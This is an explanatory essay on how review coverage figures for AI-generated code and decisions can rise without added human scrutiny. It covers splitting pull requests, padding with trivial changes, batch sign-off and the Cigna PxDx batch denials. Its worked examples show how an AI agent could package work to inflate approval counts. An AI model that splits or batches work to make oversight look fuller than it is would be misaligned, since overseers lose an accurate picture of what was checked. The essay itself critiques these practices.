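# How review coverage targets for AI-produced work can be met by changing what is counted

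## What a review coverage figure counts

Review coverage is the share of a body of work that human reviewers have checked. Organizations that delegate work to AI systems can report it as a sign that people still oversee what the systems produce. A software company might report the share of AI-written code changes that an engineer approved, and an insurer the share of automated claim decisions that a claims handler looked at. Coverage is appealing because it is a single percentage, and workflow software often stores the approvals it is based on. But the percentage can also rise without anyone reading more of the work, because it depends on how people calculate it.

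### The formula and its three choices

Written out, review coverage is

C = R / N

where R is the number of items that the organization credits as reviewed by a human, and N is the number of items in the population, meaning all the items that the organization claims to describe. Somebody has to make three choices before either number exists.

A review coverage figure depends partly on the unit being counted. In software, the unit is usually the pull request, a set of code changes that a developer or an AI agent submits for approval before it joins the shared code. A corrected typo and a rewritten payment system can each be one pull request. An insurer may count claims, a call center may count transcripts, and a research group may count whole projects.

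A coverage figure also depends on what counts as a review. The rule may accept a click on "approve", or it may require the reviewer to leave a comment, run the code, or spend some minimum time on the item. It may also accept a check by the author or by another AI system. The software vendor LinearB's *AI Review Coverage*, for example, is the percentage of newly opened pull requests that received at least one AI review, whether or not a human reviewed them.

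The remaining choice is which items to include in the population. LinearB counts opened pull requests, whereas others count only those merged into the shared code. An organization may also leave out automated updates, documentation or experimental work. All of these choices can be reasonable, and two honest organizations can make them differently. A reader learns very little from "80% reviewed" without knowing which choices were made.

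### What one published definition records

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives an unusually explicit definition of "review rate": the share of merged pull requests that received at least one formal review from a human other than the author within eight weeks of being submitted. The study compared open-source AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in the first quarter of 2024 with those in the three quarters from late 2025 to June 2026. These projects had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

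This definition is careful, but it still records only whether a review took place. A pull request counts as reviewed whether the reviewer works through every line or approves it after ten seconds, and having ten reviewers on a difficult change adds no more to the figure than having one.

Bodkin and colleagues also counted the inline comments that human reviewers left, and found that these became less frequent even where the review rate held steady. For pull requests without detected AI use, the review rate stayed at roughly 80%, about where it had been in early 2024, while human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For pull requests with traces of AI use, comments fell to 36% of the early-2024 level.

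Comments are a rough stand-in for scrutiny, the attention and competence that reviewers apply. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may leave none, and the comment rate drops whenever code grows faster than commentary. By mid-2026, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments across 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough because the median for contributors and the pooled comment rate do not combine exactly. The decline fits a fairly fixed amount of human attention spread over more work. Bodkin and colleagues call it only suggestive of reduced attention, which seems right.

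Their results also depended on the choice of population and weighting, even though nobody had a target to meet. They set apart 42 "fleet operators", accounts that merged 300 or more pull requests in at least one quarter of the study. The review rate for these accounts fell below 30% in the full population, but the quarterly median was 40% in a constant panel of active repositories. Both figures are below the early-2024 rate of about 50%, so the rate clearly fell, but the size of the fall is uncertain. When large repositories counted for more, AI-assisted pull requests typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points below the others, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor.

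### Why demand for such figures is growing

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where AI-authored pull requests grew to about 90% of the total. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Reviewers' approvals without comments also roughly doubled.

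If the volume and coverage figures span the same months, the number of pull requests with a human review rose about 2.4 times (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89). Coverage fell because N grew faster than R. The increase in reviews is not reassuring, though, because most of the added reviews were approvals without comment.

The credit rule changes the coverage that the same company could report. Counting only human reviews, it could report 68%. Counting AI reviews as well, it could report at least 84% for the same work in the same weeks, because AI reviews reached about 84% of its pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, so the extra work shipped. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* treats the merge rate as only a coarse proxy for quality, and these figures come from a single firm.

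Evidence from elsewhere is more limited but consistent with this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes pull request volume outpacing human reviewing capacity across organizations. In its survey of developers, adopting AI review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organization METR who analyzed that figure, cautions that it does not mean research output also increased eightfold.

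It is less clear than some coverage suggests that review is already the limiting step at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint there. But Bodkin and colleagues quote a conditional statement from Anthropic, that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it.

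Some developers want to remove people from code review. *Level Up!* cites the company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. Such an organization has no use for a human coverage target, but the figure matters where an organization tells others that people are still checking.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how automation affects oversight of their own research, and that governments develop systems for confidential reporting. Chan and colleagues expect that companies will need to know whether human review is keeping pace with AI output, and that policymakers will have to decide whether to mandate minimum levels of human involvement. Review coverage would be a poor measure for such a minimum, though it is an obvious candidate because so many organizations could produce a figure quickly.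 The paper defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, and a stored approval is weak evidence of either.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

Economists call the resulting problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England in 1968. He recounts the origin of the name in *Whither Now?* (1997).

The Bank had asked Goodhart to find out whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable. His 1970 paper found a fairly stable statistical relationship, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years, the relationship for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, broke down, while the one for narrow money stayed stable. Goodhart noticed the same pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship that failed worst was almost always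 the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator.

Part of Goodhart's explanation is that banks competed so hard for deposits that some borrowers could take out loans simply to deposit the money again, arguably at a profit. This raised measured money without any matching purchase or investment. He does not claim that this accounts for everything. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, and he accepts that the boom of 1972–73 was real and got out of hand.

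Goodhart turned the observation into a joking footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia's bibliography of its conference volumes lists his paper as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, in which a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By 1997 Goodhart was leaving out "tend to" when he quoted himself.

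The softer version of Goodhart's law, in which making a measure a target weakens its link to what it stood for, is the better guide to review coverage. Before there is a target, high coverage may well go with careful review, because the same conscientious teams produce both. A target gives every team a reason to produce high coverage, whether or not they review carefully, though some of the link may survive.

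The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a similar point slightly earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference, and Manheim and Garrabrant remark that he arguably has precedence. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the process it is meant to monitor. This distortion is more worrying than a misleading figure, because a distorted review process lets flaws through.

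Campbell's examples apply readily to review. Soviet factories made the smallest nails they could when their target was the number of items, and the largest when it was weight. When managers at an employment office rated staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, ineffective interviews. Police departments under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes could fail to record complaints, which shrank the denominator. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, so the examples show that such things happen but not how often.

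### Gaming without bad intent

For review coverage, it is more useful to define "gaming" broadly, as raising a reported figure by changing how people package, credit or count the work, without adding scrutiny. The word usually suggests cheating, but this definition applies whatever the motive.

When an organization's reported coverage rises but nobody has looked harder at anything, the figure becomes less informative, and the loss is the same whether or not anyone planned it. An engineer might break large changes into small ones because the company's style guide recommends it. A vendor might ship an approval tool that by default records one click as approval of every file in a folder. An analyst might remove automated updates from the monthly report because they clutter the chart. All three may be acting sensibly, and none of them needs to know that a coverage target exists.

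Calling the engineer's habit gaming is a little unfair, but a definition that required bad intent would be almost useless to outsiders, who can often learn from the records how the counting changed but hardly ever why. Under the definition used here, the higher figure is still justified to the extent that smaller changes lead reviewers to read more carefully, because scrutiny has then increased.

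Organizations also have good reasons to change a definition, such as a unit that no longer matches how people work or a category that never belonged in the total. To make the change honestly, an organization must announce it and apply the new definition to past figures as well as new ones. If it only announces the change, readers cannot tell how much of the jump between the last old figure and the first new one came from the counting. Bodkin and colleagues use one definition for all their quarters, including the early-2024 baseline, so a change of definition cannot have produced their trends. An organization that lacks the records to recalculate old figures can publish figures under both definitions until the new series is long enough to use on its own.

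### A week's work as an example

In an invented example, a team uses AI systems to produce 100 items of code in a week, 20 large and 80 small. People spend 20 hours reviewing some of each.

| | Items produced | Lines per item | Total lines | Items reviewed | Lines reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 20 | 900 | 18,000 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Small | 80 | 25 | 2,000 | 30 | 750 |
| All | 100 | | 20,000 | 40 | 9,750 |

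Coverage is 40% by items (40/100) and 48.75% by lines (9,750/20,000). Both figures are accurate, and the line figure is higher because reviewers reviewed half of the large items but only three-eighths of the small ones. A team that switched from items to lines without telling anyone would report a gain of 8.75 percentage points for the same reviews. Recalculating earlier weeks by lines would show how much of the gain came from the switch.

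Now management sets a target of 80%, counted by items. The team has to get from 40 reviewed items to 80.

The extra work needed to reach 80% depends heavily on which items the reviewers pick. If they bring both large and small items up to 80%, they read 6 more large items and 34 more small ones. That is 6,250 lines, which takes about 13 hours at the current average speed of about 490 lines an hour. If they pick only small items, they read 40 more of those, or 1,000 lines, which takes about two hours at the same speed. It would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because even a tiny change takes time to open and understand. The team reports 80% either way, but in the second case coverage by lines rises to only 53.75%, and ten large items totaling 9,000 lines remain unread.

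Picking the small items is not gaming the target, since people did read another 1,000 lines. But it shows how little reading can be enough to meet a target that counts items.

The team can also reach 80% without spending even those two hours. It can split the work into more counted units, so that easily approved pieces make up many of the reviewed items. It can use batch sign-off, recording one approval for many items and counting each as reviewed. Or it can exclude items or whole categories from the population, so that the same 40 reviews make up a larger share of the total.

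## Splitting work into many easily approved items

The team in the example has reviewed 40 of its 100 items and has a target of 80%. If it leaves the other 60 as they are, they can make up only 20% of the total, so the total has to be at least 300. To get there without writing any new code, the team has to split its 40 reviewed items into at least 240.

The team could cut each of the ten large changes that people reviewed into 21 pieces of about 43 lines. Those 210 pieces and the 30 small reviewed items would make 240 reviewed items out of 300, so reported coverage would be 80%. Reviewers would still read the same 9,750 lines out of 20,000, so coverage by lines would stay at 48.75%. They would also still spend 20 hours, but that would average 5 minutes per credited item instead of 30. A manager who opened one of the pieces would find nothing odd about it, since the team's ordinary small changes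 are even shorter.

Adding trivial changes has almost the same effect as splitting work. If AI agents submit 200 one-line changes, such as corrected comments, and someone clicks "approve" on each, coverage rises to (40 + 200)/(100 + 200), again 80%. At ten seconds each, the approvals take about half an hour. Measured by lines, coverage is 9,950/20,200, or about 49%, even with all 200 added lines counted as reviewed.

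### The general rule

If the team splits one reviewed item into m pieces and reviewers approve them all, coverage becomes

(R + m − 1) / (N + m − 1)

If a team has reviewed R of N items, its coverage is R/N. Splitting one reviewed item into m pieces and reviewing each piece raises coverage to (R + m − 1)/(N + m − 1) as long as some items remain unreviewed, because adding the same positive number to the top and bottom of a fraction below one raises it. If the team splits an unreviewed item and nobody reviews the pieces, coverage falls to R/(N + m − 1).

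Most teams will split some of both. If the average reviewed item becomes a pieces and the average unreviewed item becomes b pieces, then

C′ / (1 − C′) = (a / b) × C / (1 − C)

where C′ is the new coverage. Each side is a number of reviewed items per unreviewed item. The team starts with 40/60, or two-thirds, and needs 4, so it has to cut its reviewed work six times as finely as the rest. A target of 95% would take 28.5 times, or 1,140 reviewed pieces. Splitting reviewed work can never produce 100% while a single item remains unreviewed.

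Only the ratio of a to b matters, so a team gains nothing by splitting everything equally finely. Splitting can even make the figure more accurate. If the team cuts all 20 large changes into 21 pieces each, including the ten that nobody read, it reports 240/500, or 48%. That is close to the 48.75% by lines, because the counted units are now more alike in size.

| | Items counted | Items reviewed | Coverage by items | Coverage by lines |
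|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 40% | 48.75% |
| Reviewed large changes split | 300 | 240 | 80% | 48.75% |
| 200 one-line changes added | 300 | 240 | 80% | 49.3% |
| All large changes split | 500 | 240 | 48% | 48.75% |

Splitting unreviewed work can raise coverage if reviewers approve the easy pieces. For example, one of the unread 900-line changes could be split into nine trivial pieces of ten lines each and a core of 810 lines. If nobody reads any of it, coverage falls from 40% to 36.7%. If reviewers approve the nine trivial pieces, coverage rises to 45%, even though the 810 lines most likely to contain a serious mistake are still unread.

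### Why splitting is cheap, and often unplanned

A developer who splits a large change by hand has to find places to cut, keep the software working after every piece, and describe each piece for the reviewer. This is tedious, which limits how much people do it. An AI agent can do most of this work from one instruction, and a standing instruction to keep pull requests under 50 lines applies to everything the agent writes afterwards. The extra pieces still require more computing time and automated test runs, but they take little of the developer's time.

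The number of pull requests in a piece of work depends largely on settings. Bodkin and colleagues describe research contributions that may consist of hundreds of commits (saved sets of edits) with many pull requests, or of hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. An organization could split the same contribution into five pull requests or fifty.

People may split work into smaller items without thinking about coverage. A company that rewards people for the number of changes they merge gives them a reason to submit three small changes instead of one larger one. If this were the only incentive, they would split reviewed and unreviewed work to about the same degree, and coverage would stay roughly the same.

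Ordinary review habits can make the splitting uneven. A reviewer who opens a 900-line change may well ask the author to break it up, but nobody asks this of a change that merges unread. Reviewed work then counts as many small items while unreviewed work stays in large ones, which raises coverage. Reviewers and authors may believe, with some justification, that they are improving the review process.

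### A company that set out to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines a company with a public target for a count that splitting work could inflate. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of this mid-sized business software company told its research and development staff to use AI to double engineering productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The paper's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

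Early adopters of AI tools were already unusually productive, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead measured how each developer's output changed after that developer started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. It cancels out the effect of any splitting that the whole company took up at once. For example, if every developer responded to the mandate by producing 10% more pull requests from the same work, the estimate would not include that 10%.

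The study's design cannot remove splitting that starts when a developer adopts AI. Agents can easily split work, so this is a real possibility, and the researchers tested for it. If splitting explained the increase in pull requests, the median pull request should have become smaller. Instead, it grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The researchers estimate that, within developers, the number of pull requests grew about 1.8 times by April 2026. The number of changed lines grew about 2.2 times, and splitting alone cannot produce those extra lines.

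The timing of the increase also doesn't fit well with a simple response to the target. Output barely changed when the mandate was announced. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising for months as the developer used it more. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks are good evidence that the company did not reach its target by splitting the same code into smaller pieces, but weaker evidence that it did twice as much useful work. The researchers acknowledge that AI systems may write longer code for the same task, and this can hide splitting. Suppose a task that once took 35 lines now takes 122, and the developer submits it as two pull requests of 61 lines each. The median pull request length rises just as it did at this company, although one task now counts as two. The number of files per pull request stayed the same, which is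 some evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

The growth in code is also less certain than the growth in pull requests, which is another reason for caution. In a stricter model that compares developers only with colleagues in the same month, starting to use AI raised the number of pull requests by about 15%, but the estimated rise of about 6% in changed lines could be due to chance. Lines per pull request still rose slightly in that model, so this result isn't evidence of splitting either.

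The researchers also sorted pull requests by type and found that those for new features grew 2.1 times and those for bug fixes 2.6 times. They relied mainly on titles and had no issue tracker or release records, so a feature delivered in three pull requests counts three times. The study therefore distinguishes smaller items from larger ones fairly well but doesn't show whether the extra items accomplished more.

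As the number of pull requests rose, the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. Among pull requests that drew human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first comment to completion in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge, so careful review did not get faster. The company kept up by letting more of its work bypass these reviewers, and late in the period it began using AI review with automatic approval.

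The measures show no sudden collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes declined slightly, and bug fixes did not disproportionately follow AI-authored changes in the next one or two weeks. But these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

The company's target was for output, so nobody had a reason to make sure that the additional pull requests were the ones that got reviewed. A coverage target would have given people that reason.

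### Splitting to stay under a limit

An organization short of reviewers may decide that small changes can skip full review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends that companies decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review. The number of lines is an easy criterion to automate, but a line limit also gives people a reason to split their work that is unrelated to coverage, since smaller changes can skip full review.

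With a 50-line limit, a developer can submit a 900-line change as 19 pieces of 47 or 48 lines, none of which needs a full review. If this was one of the ten large changes that the example team used to read, people now read 8,850 lines of the week's code, and coverage by lines falls from 48.75% to 44.25%. Coverage by items falls to 33% (39/118) if the pieces count as unreviewed, but rises to 49% (58/118) if a quick click on each piece counts as a review.

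This problem has a long history in public purchasing, where many governments require open competition only above a certain contract value. The Open Contracting Partnership (2020) describes a Spanish case in which authorities spent €49,000 on kitchen equipment in the summer of 2018. The law required an open tender for goods worth more than €15,000. The authorities signed six smaller contracts with the same company in less than two months, for items including ovens, a fridge, cupboards and a water heater.

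The largest of the six was for €14,851.24, according to Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020), which brought the case to light. Each contract was under the limit, so the breach appears only when someone adds them up. The Spanish rule in force when Civio published its findings barred an authority from awarding one company several small contracts that together exceeded the limit.

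The Czech Republic offers better evidence than one kitchen of how common the practice is, because a reform in July 2006 created procurement thresholds where there had been none. Below them, officials no longer had to open the competition to everyone and could instead invite at least five bidders of their own choosing. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, compared purchase values before and after the reform and found that they bunched just below the new thresholds, most clearly in construction and services.

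Their conference draft, *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), covers more than 45,000 purchases worth about $52 billion. Its estimates may differ from the published ones. After the reform, the number of purchases within 250,000 crowns (about $12,500) below the threshold rose by 156% in construction, 113% in goods and 182% in services. Using a different method, Palguta and Pertold estimated that there were 1,364 more purchases just below the thresholds than a smooth distribution would have produced, an excess equal to about 11% of all purchases under the new procedure. Construction purchases kept bunching at the legal limit even as construction prices rose, so a change in what the government needed is an unlikely explanation.

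The published article reports that purchases just below the limit were also three times as likely to go to a company that could hide its owners. A wish to save paperwork would not obviously explain this, since officials chose the bidders and could have avoided such firms.

However, bunching below a limit does not prove that work was split. The Czech rule applied to the anticipated value of a whole project, which officials estimated themselves, so they could also get under the limit by lowering the estimate. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, separated the two practices in Colombian data from 2018 to early 2024. They used the fact that splitting increases the number of contracts while lowering a contract's value does not, and they also looked for contracts from the same buyer with similar dates, types, values and durations. Officials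 mostly lowered values around the smaller of two legal thresholds, while splitting seemed to be the main practice around the larger one. A developer facing a line limit could likewise either split a change or shorten it, for instance by leaving out the tests.

Avoiding scrutiny did not always make the purchases worse. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm to procurement outcomes, though in Colombia even the simpler procedures were auctions. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found that United States federal contracts also bunched at a threshold, and that the contracts under more scrutiny performed worse afterwards. A review requirement for code can also be a bad one, and people who work around it may save time that the review would have wasted. But an organization that reports high coverage can hardly use this defense, because the figure is meant to show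 that the scrutiny took place.

In these cases, the official wants a purchase to escape a procedure and succeeds only if it gets less scrutiny. A team with a coverage target wants the reviewed share of its work to look larger, which it can achieve while reviewers read exactly what they read before. Splitting to avoid a limit also produces a cluster of items just below it. Splitting to raise coverage need not, because the team can cut the pieces to any size as long as it cuts the reviewed work more finely than the rest.

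### The case for small changes

The best argument for splitting work is that small changes are easier to review well. Guidance on code review commonly recommends them, for persuasive reasons. A reviewer reading 900 lines has to keep track of many interactions at once and will probably start to skim, but can check every line of a 43-line change with one stated purpose. If a small change later causes trouble, the team can undo it without losing everything else. On this view, the extra credit is partly earned, because the same 20 hours of review would catch more.

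*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* gives this view only indirect support. As the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, the share with a written human comment fell by almost half, as expected if larger changes get more superficial reviews. But the load on each reviewer doubled over the same period, which alone could explain the fall. The researchers also adjust for size in some comparisons because larger changes attract more review attention. That does not settle the matter, because a 900-line change could easily draw more comments than a 43-line one and still get fewer per line. A proper test would give comparable reviewers the same code, whole or in pieces, and count the defects they find.

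Splitting also uses up reviewing time. If it takes one minute to open each item and work out what it is for, the 200 extra items in the example take 200 minutes, a sixth of the team's 20 hours. Reviewers would have to read the remaining code noticeably better to make up for the lost time.

Even if splitting work into small pieces greatly improves review, it helps only the code that somebody reads. Nobody on the example team has looked at 10,250 of the lines, and splitting the other 9,750 doesn't change that. Better review of about half the code is a good reason to split it, but it doesn't justify reporting 80% coverage.

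### Faults that appear only when the pieces meet

Splitting can also make review worse by hiding faults that arise only when the pieces are combined. For example, an AI agent reorganizing a customer database might open a pull request that moves a permission check from the function that deletes records to the web page that calls it. The reviewer confirms that this page is the function's only caller and that the check still works. Another pull request adds a nightly clean-up job that calls the delete function directly. Its reviewer remembers that the function checks permissions and sees no problem, but once both are merged, the job deletes records without a permission check.

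Both reviewers did their job, and review coverage is two changes out of two. Both changes may also pass their automated tests if the agent prepared them from the same earlier version of the code. But once the team merges them, the clean-up job can delete records without any permission check. A person reading the two changes together would have a fair chance of noticing this.

Whether splitting helps therefore depends on where the work is divided and whether anyone still reviews the whole. A reviewer should be able to judge, test and undo each piece without needing the others. When pieces do depend on each other, the reviewer has to see them together, or someone has to review the combined result before it is used. The team should also split its work the same way whether or not it expects a review. Splitting that fails these conditions may raise the number of approvals without improving the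 review.

The intention behind a split is harder to judge. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Contract splitting*, purchasing guidance from the body that tackles fraud in England's health service, accepts that there may be good operational reasons to split a piece of work, and advises organizations to record those reasons and keep the records for later examination. A software team could do the same by including a sentence in each pull request that explains the split and links to the related pieces.

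Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose auditing "contributions", a unit that doesn't depend on how the work is split. They define a contribution by its purpose and effect, whatever its size and however people or AI systems produced it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, and the people responsible have to show that between them they understand every key aspect. The database reorganization would be one contribution whether the agent submitted it as two pull requests or two hundred. Someone still has to decide where one contribution ends and the next begins, and a team under pressure could try to influence that decision too. But the team would have to argue that the permission check and the clean-up job served different purposes, which is harder than telling an agent to make smaller pull requests.

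## Counting one sign-off as the review of every item in a batch

Even a unit that nobody can split, such as the "contribution" that Bodkin and colleagues propose, leaves open what counts as a review. With batch sign-off, a manager on the example team can select 40 of the 60 unreviewed items and click "approve" once. Coverage then rises from 40/100 to 80/100, although the team has made only one more review decision and nobody has read any more code.

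If R of N items have been reviewed, signing off k unreviewed items at once raises reported coverage from R/N to (R + k)/N. The batch can include every unreviewed item, so a team can report 100% coverage after a single click, which it could never do by splitting reviewed work into smaller items.

Counting lines instead of items doesn't help much either. Splitting items didn't change line coverage, but a batch sign-off raises it because the team counts every line in the batch as reviewed.

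| | Review decisions | Coverage by items | Coverage by lines | Lines people read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 40% | 48.75% | 48.75% |
| Batch of 40 small items | 41 | 80% | 53.75% | 48.75% |
| Batch of 10 large and 30 small items | 41 | 80% | 97.5% | 48.75% |
| Batch of all 60 unread items | 41 | 100% | 100% | 48.75% |

Larger unread changes in a signed-off batch raise the reported review coverage more when it is measured in lines. A team could therefore impress someone who distrusts item counts by putting its largest unread changes in the batch.

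### How one click becomes forty reviews

Suppose AI agents open 40 pull requests overnight, and all of them pass their automated tests. The review tool lists them by title, with a green mark beside each. An engineer looks down the list and clicks "approve all". The tool then records the engineer's name, the date and the word "approved" on each of the 40 pull requests. Each entry looks the same as one for a pull request that someone spent an hour reviewing, although matching timestamps may show that the 40 were approved together.

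The engineer did approve the list, and nobody lied, but the software turned that one approval into 40 statements that each seem to describe an examination. An organization could avoid this by storing the approval once, with a note of what was on the screen at the time.

Whether one sign-off should count as 40 reviews depends largely on what the screen showed. If the engineer scrolled through 40 one-line corrections and could see each in full, 40 is a fair count. If the screen showed only titles, the engineer reviewed only the titles. It also matters that the software chose the items. An item it included by mistake looks like all the others, and removing it usually takes more effort than approving the whole batch.

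### Cigna's batches of denials

The best-documented example of batch sign-off comes from health insurance. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which amounts to a 100% coverage target for such denials. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, signed these denials in batches.

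Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The company listed the tests and procedures it accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares claims with the list and flags those where the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis. According to former employees, Cigna's medical directors then signed the denials in batches, without opening any patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ...".

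Company documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, and two others handled more than 80,000 and more than 63,000.

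These counts come from a monthly scorecard that Cigna sent its medical directors, listing how many PxDx cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said the numbers were denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. The scorecard showed how quickly each doctor cleared cases but not whether the doctor had looked at any of them, and coverage calculated from signatures would be 100% either way.

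Cigna had a financial reason to work in batches. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, explained that it often cost more to review a cheap claim than to pay it. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna had therefore been paying many cheap claims without reviewing them.

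In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It added the test to its PxDx list after its officials estimated that doing so would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than an individual review would have cost.

Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx cases. He defended the system on the grounds that it was meant to stop payment for care Cigna considered unnecessary or even harmful, and that reviewing each rejection by hand would have required many more medical directors.

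Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed his own doctor's suspicion of a deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records contained no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer judged it necessary, and Cigna paid. The fairly absurd answer to his first appeal shows that an individual review can go wrong too. One case cannot show how often PxDx denials were mistaken, and neither can the number of appeals, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

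Another Cigna case shows what careful reading can catch. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (2024), Rucker and Armstrong describe the experience of Debby Day, who worked for the company for nearly 15 years. She noticed that a nurse had listed the mother as the patient in the file of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Correcting this avoided an almost certain denial. Day says her managers didn't want to hear about such mistakes and told her to work faster.

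### Cigna's account of the system

Cigna called the original report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments for common, relatively cheap procedures. According to AIS Health's *News Briefs*, the company also said that the system automatically pays the "vast majority" of the claims it checks. Cigna told InsuranceNewsNet that patients do not lose care, because the review happens after treatment, and that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

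Cigna gives its most detailed public explanation in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides of a lawsuit submitted to the court. According to Cigna, the medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. The company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't offer another one there.

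In both accounts, software selects the claims and a doctor signs off on the denials. They differ on whether the doctor looked at each claim and for how long. If Cigna is right, its doctors checked that the software had applied company policy correctly, which is a real but narrow review. That check would be hard to do in a second or two, so the disputed time per claim matters a great deal. The share of claims that PxDx pays is irrelevant because the review requirement applies to denials.

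### What the court decided in March 2025

Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. Their complaint relied on ProPublica's figures and made three claims, two under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employee benefit plans, and one under California's law against unfair competition. Cigna asked the court to dismiss all three. On March 31, 2025, the court allowed two of them to go ahead, each for only some of the six named plaintiffs.

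| Legal claim | Who could continue | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denial of benefits (ERISA) | Nobody | The plaintiffs had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to the benefits |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas | The plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary |
| Unfair competition (California) | Dababneh and Abbas | State law allows only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary; Rentsch sued too late |

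The other three plaintiffs, Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow, could not pursue the two surviving claims because the court found that PxDx had not handled their cases. A Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that the company sends a separate letter for each PxDx denial and that there were no such letters for these three. They had no evidence to the contrary. Patients can rarely see how an insurer processed a claim, so this is hard for them to contest.

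Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's main argument, which was that its doctors did make the decisions because they used the system. In his view, a promise that a medical director will decide cannot mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the California claim, he added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm. ERISA overrides many state laws, but he held that the California law falls under an exception for laws that regulate insurance.

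The ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. At this stage, a judge generally assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Courthouse News noted in its report on the decision that the judge does not rule on the merits. The 1.2-second figure in the order came from the complaint, which took it from ProPublica, so the order is not a second source for it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

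Abbas left the case on August 12, 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Dababneh and Rentsch remain, but under the 2025 order only Dababneh can still pursue the unfair competition claim. In a joint filing of August 24, 2026, the parties reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They coordinated witness interviews with those in a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The court had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

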